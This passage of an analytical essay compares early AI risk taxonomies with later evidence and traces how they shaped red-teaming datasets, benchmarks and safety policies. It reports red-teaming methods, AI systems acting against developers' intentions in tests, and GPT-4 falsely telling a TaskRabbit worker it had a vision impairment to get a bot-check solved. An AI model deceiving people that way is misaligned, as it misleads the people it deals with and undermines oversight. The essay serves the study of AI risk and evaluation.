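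DeepMind's team labelled correct guesses about people's private information an "anticipated" risk, and models have now been shown to make them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify the person behind an anonymous online account. In one test, models matched users of the forum Hacker News to their LinkedIn profiles. They found up to 68% of the true matches while keeping 90% of their guesses correct. The best older method found almost none. The researchers could check the answers only for people whose identities they already knew, and such people may be less careful than those trying hard to hide. Still, work that once required a patient investigator now costs little, and both stalkers and governments looking for their critics could use it.

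The environmental harm is harder to summarise, because the energy used per request has fallen while total use has grown. Elsworth and colleagues at Google (2025) measured the electricity used by a typical text request to the company's Gemini assistant and got 0.24 watt-hours, about what a television uses in nine seconds. A billion such requests a day would need about 88 gigawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency (2025), in *Energy and AI*, estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, nearly five thousand times as much, and projected that this would more than double by 2030. Short text chats therefore account for very little of the total. The rest includes training, video, long-running agents and computing unrelated to AI, and companies publish much less about how it is divided among them. Bender and colleagues were right to ask for energy figures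 in 2021, and the published figures still leave out much of the important detail.

Of the harms the taxonomies focused on, disinformation has the most mixed recent evidence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot secretly argued against each user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved their opinions by 21 points.

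This result is reassuring about the risk that a popular assistant could quietly shift the views of everyone who uses it, but much less so about persuasion in general, because the open conversation worked so well. The hidden arguments may have had less effect partly because someone who rarely brings up economic policy would hear few of them. The experiment also covered only one policy, and a one-point shift across a whole country could still decide a close election.

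The experiment also did not test whether machine-written messages can create false majorities, the risk that worried Weidinger and colleagues most. Readers might resist the arguments in each message and still come away with a false idea of what most people think.

### The placements and the evidence

The placements in this table are those of DeepMind's two taxonomies.

| Risk | Placement in 2021 or 2022 | Standing in late 2026 | Kind of evidence |
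|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Anticipated | Happening, and increasing | A documented espionage campaign; official reports of attacks; tests on simulated networks |
| Biological weapons | Not mentioned | Large uplift on paper, none detected in the laboratory | Controlled studies of novices; developers' precautions |
| Autonomous weapons | Anticipated in 2021; dropped from the entry in 2022 | A subject of dispute between a government and a developer | Court rulings and public statements, with no documented use of Claude |
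| Surveillance by governments | Anticipated | Models have the ability; disputed in the same case | Tests on anonymous accounts; court rulings |
| AI systems acting against their developers' intentions | Set aside | Happened during tests, with outside victims | Two incident reports from 2026 |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | Set aside | Has not happened | Argument, supported by longer task lengths and failures of containment |
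| Discrimination | Observed | Persists | Controlled tests of a model |
| False information | Observed | Persists | Journalists' ratings of answers |
| Disinformation | Anticipated in 2021; observed in 2022 | Open persuasion works; covert persuasion has had little effect | A large experiment |
| Privacy | Leaks observed; inference anticipated | Inference now works at scale | Tests on accounts with known owners |
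| Energy use | Observed | Lower per request, higher in total | A company's measurements; international estimates |

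## How the taxonomies shaped tests and rules

A risk's place in a taxonomy matters in practice only if people use the taxonomy to decide what to test or forbid. Several teams used DeepMind's 2021 report this way within two years, while others built tests that drew little from it.

### Sparrow's 23 rules

DeepMind itself made the most direct use of the taxonomy. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) described Sparrow, a chatbot that answered questions and could search Google for evidence. Ten of the paper's 34 authors had also co-written the taxonomy.

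They gave Sparrow 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Paid participants each saw one rule and tried to steer a conversation so that the chatbot would break it. The team used the participants' verdicts to train a second model, which estimated whether a reply broke a given rule. Sparrow's own training then rewarded each reply s in a conversation c roughly as follows:

R(s | c) = Preference(s | c) + (1/n) · Σ Ruleᵢ(s | c) − penalties

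The first term predicts how much people would prefer the reply, the second averages the scores for obeying each of n rules, and the penalties are for length and bad formatting. If no rule covers a harm, the harm doesn't affect the second term, so training discourages it only if people happen to dislike replies that involve it.

None of Sparrow's rules mentions weapons, malware or hacking. Glaese and colleagues drew on the taxonomy's areas on discrimination and toxicity, misinformation, and human-computer interaction, but did not use those on malicious uses and information hazards. The closest rule to one on weapons is a general ban on harmful statements, which they added for an experiment comparing general rules with specific ones. The closest to an autonomy rule forbids Sparrow to claim that it has acted in the real world, because it "can only converse". The team classed such claims as misinformation.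 They were worried that a chatbot would lie about having done something, such as sending an email, rather than that it would take unwanted actions.

Glaese and colleagues chose harms that a short rule could describe and that training on human judgements could reduce, and they say they did not aim for completeness. A rule against explaining how to build a weapon would seem to meet both conditions, though ordinary raters could not have told whether the explanation was correct.

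The taxonomy influenced the choice of rules. Sparrow's base model rarely produced harmful language unless someone provoked it, so the team looked for possible failures in the literature instead of basing rules on failures they had seen. They also added a rule against endorsing conspiracy theories because McGuffie and Newhouse had documented that risk with GPT-3, although they noted that the taxonomy does not mention it. They could have added a weapons rule in the same way, but in 2022 nobody had published comparable evidence about language models and weapons.

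Having a rule against a harm did not guarantee that training would reduce it. After training, Sparrow broke a rule in only 8% of conversations in which participants tried to make it do so. But on one test of gender stereotypes, its bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. The rule against stereotypes covers single statements, whereas this kind of bias shows up only across many answers.

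### What HELM could measure

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), by Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford, combines 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising news, with seven kinds of measurement. It covers 98 of the 112 possible combinations. A later survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), lists the seven as accuracy, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

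This design favours harms that can turn up in any task. A summary of a news story might be toxic or biased, so a program can check every summary for both. A summary will almost never contain instructions for a weapon, so testing for those would take a separate scenario. HELM had separate tests for disinformation. It also included programming problems, but only to test whether models could solve them, not whether they would write malware. None of the seven measurements covers weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action. Liang and colleagues did include a section on missing evaluations that they thought should have priority.

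### Anthropic's red-teaming data

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to get its models to produce "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The workers made 38,961 attempts between November 2021 and June 2022. Two of the researchers, Deep Ganguli and Jack Clark, had also co-written the summary of the GPT-3 workshop.

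The crowdworkers chose their own topics rather than working from a taxonomy. Reviewers applied one afterwards, when they labelled 1,000 of the conversations with tags from a list of 20. Ganguli and colleagues had compiled the list from DeepMind's taxonomy, an OpenAI paper, companies' moderation guidelines and the 100 most harmful conversations in their own data. The tags included weapons but not hacking. The five most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Anthropic's short memo on the same research, maps the attacks in clusters with labels such as theft, piracy, drug smuggling and animal abuse. No cluster is labelled as weapons or hacking.

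The models had been trained on some Python code, but the team found no attacks that asked for code, such as a program to overwhelm a website with traffic. The team had kept the instructions open to encourage creativity, and suggests that others could instead assign people to each type of attack in a taxonomy such as DeepMind's. Anyone who had done that in 2022 would have had somebody try the attacks in DeepMind's 200-word entry on code for cyberattacks, and so would have tested that risk more than the crowdworkers did by themselves.

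Some crowdworkers asked how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine. Ganguli and colleagues were not sure they knew enough about weapons or chemistry to judge the answers, and proposed bringing in specialist organisations. Anthropic later did so, and its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* reports more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. The experts tested whether a model could produce harmful biological information, including how to design and acquire weapons.

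The crowdworkers' judgements had effects beyond Anthropic because Meta also used the data in safety training for Llama 2-Chat, whose parameters anyone can download (Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter, 2024). Their paper, *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, groups the attacks by topic and matches the groups to categories based on DeepMind's. Of the 24,017 attacks in the three categories they could match reliably, 12,397 were malicious uses, 9,907 were discrimination or hate, and 1,713 were information hazards.

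The most common type of attack fell in the one category where DeepMind had labelled every risk "anticipated" in 2021. But Harandizadeh and colleagues used a broader version of this category than DeepMind's, which also covered ordinary crimes such as drug smuggling.

They also found that Anthropic's scoring model, trained on the crowdworkers' choices, rated successful information-hazard attacks as less harmful than the other two kinds. The result is uncertain because there were only 309 of these attacks. A plausible explanation is that most people recognise an insult immediately, while the danger in a piece of information may be clear only to an expert.

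### Do-Not-Answer and its categories

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Do-Not-Answer*, collected 939 requests that a responsible model should refuse, and used DeepMind's areas to organise them.

| Category | Requests |
|---|---|
| Information hazards | 248 |
| Malicious uses | 243 |
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 176 |
| Misinformation harms | 155 |
| Human-chatbot interaction harms | 117 |

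Wang and colleagues left out DeepMind's sixth area, on automation, access and the environment, which a tester can't examine by asking a chatbot questions. They kept DeepMind's other headings but changed the proportions, with more requests about malicious uses than about discrimination. Weapons and cyberattacks still had no heading of their own, and autonomy risk had no place at all.

Wang and colleagues justify the collection by the need to find "dangerous capabilities", but a refusal test does not measure capability. It records only whether the model declines, so a model can fail by giving useless bomb instructions or pass despite being able to give excellent ones. Refusal and capability are both worth measuring, because a developer who tests only refusals will not find out what happens when someone gets round them, as the attackers did with Claude Code in 2025.

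Taxonomies sometimes named weapons in a heading but included little else about them. *BeaverTails* (2023), another collection of questions and answers for safety training, has a category called "Drug Abuse, Weapons, Banned Substance", but its description covers only illegal drugs, prescription drugs and other banned substances.

### GPT-4 and the plan for extreme risks

In August 2022, two months after DeepMind's conference paper dropped weapons from its cyber entry, OpenAI began asking outside experts to test its newly trained model, GPT-4. More than 50 took part, including specialists in cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. OpenAI published their findings in March 2023 in the GPT-4 system card, a document on the model's risks and safeguards.

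The testers concluded that GPT-4 could save time for someone researching a weapon but was not enough by itself to produce one. It could draft phishing emails and explain some software flaws but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested early versions and found that they could not effectively copy themselves, acquire resources or avoid shutdown.

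In one of the center's exercises, with a researcher carrying out some of the steps, GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. This fits Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception, because a false belief led the worker to do something that helped the model.

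The system card also covers stereotypes, privacy, false information and overreliance. OpenAI put both families of harm in one document less than a year after DeepMind's team, and Hendrycks and Mazeika, published lists with almost no overlap.

Two months later, Toby Shevlane and colleagues set out a general plan in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They list nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, acquiring weapons, deceiving people, planning over long periods, and a model spreading copies of itself beyond its developer's control. They recommend testing whether a model has such capabilities and whether it tends to use them harmfully. Autonomy risk depends on both, and a list of harmful requests can't test either very well.

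Will Hawkins and Iason Gabriel, two of the 23 people who wrote DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy, also signed this plan. So did Jack Clark and Jess Whittlestone, who had argued against dividing AI problems into near-term and long-term ones. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the taxonomy and was one of Sparrow's supervisors, later became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, which built the Zero Energy range. Signing a paper with many authors does not show how much someone shaped it, but these careers make it hard to describe the field as two hostile camps. The public argument over the pause letter that spring was hostile, but the division inside DeepMind looks more like one between projects.

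### How later lists combined the risks

In October 2023 Weidinger and colleagues published their third taxonomy, which again included weapons. It lists help with cyberattacks and weapon development under malicious use. It also has an entry on spreading dangerous information, such as how to make a biological hazard, which "information hazards" in the first two versions did not cover. The team proposed testing at three levels: the model alone, people using the model, and the effects on society.

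Gabriel and colleagues went further in April 2024 with a book-length report, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, whose contributors included Weidinger, Kenton and Renee Shelby. The report is about AI agents that plan and carry out actions for a user, so it drops the earlier assumption that a model only produces text. It has chapters on safety, malicious use, privacy, misinformation, access and the environment. It covers both misaligned agents and social harms, which DeepMind had addressed in separate papers in 2021.

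Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, give a philosophical argument for combining them. They define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and call it arbitrary to separate bias or privacy from catastrophe. They point out that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, who gets funding, and whom politicians consult. The old division persists in their own paper, though. When they summarise the 2023 DeepMind taxonomy, they mention bias, toxicity, misinformation, privacy, overreliance, jobs and the environment, but leave out the cyberattacks and weapons it also covers. They then turn to Hendrycks and colleagues for terrorism and war.

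A broad definition doesn't help anyone decide what to test first, and the lists that companies use in practice are narrower. In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of generative AI that lists 12 risks. It covers risks for which there was already evidence and leaves out speculative ones from more advanced systems, much as DeepMind's team had done in 2022. But by then, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons counted among the risks with evidence.

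AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, scores chatbots' replies to harmful requests. In version 1.1, indiscriminate weapons have their own category, while hacking is grouped with fraud under non-violent crimes, according to *Hazard reference*, a guide from the software company Akka. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies only to developers of the most capable models and lists four systemic risks they must assess.

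| List | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control over AI | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2021 | Share one of 21 entries with cyberattacks | Share that entry | Set aside | First of six areas |
| NIST, 2024 | CBRN, one of 12 risks | Within information security, one of 12 risks | No entry | Harmful bias, one of 12 risks |
| AILuminate, version 1.1 | Own category | Within non-violent crimes | No category | Hate has its own category |
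| EU code, 2025 | CBRN, one of four risks | One of four risks | One of four risks | Not among the four |

The fourth risk in the EU code is harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so discrimination could still be covered. But a company can more easily overlook a risk it has to identify for itself than one the code names.

Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, sorted 15 harm categories based on AILuminate under the EU's list of risks. They used only CBRN, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and put nothing under loss of control. The EU's list also looks narrow here, because categories such as privacy violations, defamation and sexual content had to go under one of those three risks, though they don't obviously fit any of them.

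Loss of control is missing partly for a technical reason. A benchmark that sends a request and scores the reply cannot show what an agent would do over several hours with access to a network. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) leave the risk out of their comparison of 33 moderation filters because they consider it not applicable to testing such filters. That is reasonable, since filters are meant to recognise harmful requests and replies. But a developer could do well on every request-and-reply benchmark without learning anything about the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems.

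Waibl and colleagues also complain that some existing taxonomies have several entries on cyberattacks but group assault, drug offences and harassment in one. In 2021, cyberattacks and weapons had shared an entry. Waibl and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers in their data were factually correct, because this was outside their expertise and a filter does not need that information. Anthropic's crowdworkers had similarly lacked expertise in 2022.

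Companies' safety policies have moved furthest from the early taxonomies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that the policies concentrate on fixed categories such as CBRN and cyber-offence. They called measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified risks. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The criteria were demanding, and the scores cover only written commitments, not companies' conduct.

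These policies now have legal weight. Developers of the most capable models must give regulators one if they sign the EU code, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy. A company may therefore have made an enforceable promise about a risk only if its policy lists that risk. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues asked for tests that would discover unexpected abilities, but companies have adopted such tests less readily than they have covered the hazards that worried the group.

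### Did thin entries delay testing?

The early taxonomies do not seem to have held back tests of weapons, cyber and autonomy risks. OpenAI knew this literature well, so a delay should have been visible there, but the company tested Codex on parts of a cyberattack before DeepMind's report came out and had experts test GPT-4 for all three risks within months of the report's conference version. Each time, OpenAI had a new and more capable model to assess. This fits the view that developers waited to run these tests until they had models that might be dangerous enough to need them.

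That explanation works for tests of ability. In 2021 and 2022, an elaborate test of whether a model could help make a pathogen would have been expensive, and the model would probably have scored poorly. Few developers would have paid for such a test just to get a baseline. Refusal tests are different, because a model can refuse to help build a bomb without being good at chemistry. Anthropic's crowdworkers were making such requests by mid-2022, and DeepMind could have given Sparrow a rule about them even if it would have answered them badly. For refusal tests and rules, the choice of categories probably did matter. Glaese and colleagues took most of their rules on harm from the areas that the taxonomy treated as established, and Sparrow had no specific training against helping with weapons or malware.

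Cost and expertise explain some of the pattern that the taxonomies and the models' abilities don't explain. Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, and they needed no special knowledge to find insults and stereotypes. Testing for biological weapons required scarce experts, many hours with each model, and secure handling of the results. A team with a limited budget would have started with discrimination and toxicity even if DeepMind's taxonomy had put weapons first.

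*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), by Maribeth Rauh and colleagues, is the best survey of the safety evaluations that existed by then. It reviewed more than 200 and found three gaps. Few evaluations covered images, sound or video, several ethical and social risks had no evaluations, and most evaluations tested the model alone without considering its users or its effects on society. Some of the social harms that the taxonomies emphasised were among those left unmeasured, which suggests that a prominent place in a taxonomy did not reliably lead to a test. Researchers seem to have tested the harms they could score from a model's text, so a taxonomy could only influence which of those harms they tested.

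Unpublished work limits what the review by Rauh and colleagues can show. A company that tested a model in 2022 for help with weapons would have had good reasons to keep the questions and results secret, while a stereotype test was safe to publish and likely to be cited. The published record therefore probably understates early work on weapons.

Citations are also weak evidence of influence. Ganguli and colleagues cite DeepMind's taxonomy as one of several sources for their tags, but they might have chosen the same tags without it. Settling the question would require early drafts of these tests, records of the categories each team considered and rejected, and the dates of tests that companies never published. Interviews could supply some of this. It would be better still to compare developers that relied on the taxonomies with developers that had similar models and budgets but didn't rely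 on them. However, there were only a handful of such developers in 2022, and their staff read the same papers and moved between the same companies.

The taxonomies' thin entries probably delayed some cheap tests, such as checking whether a chatbot refuses to help with malware, by perhaps a year. There is little evidence that they delayed expensive tests.
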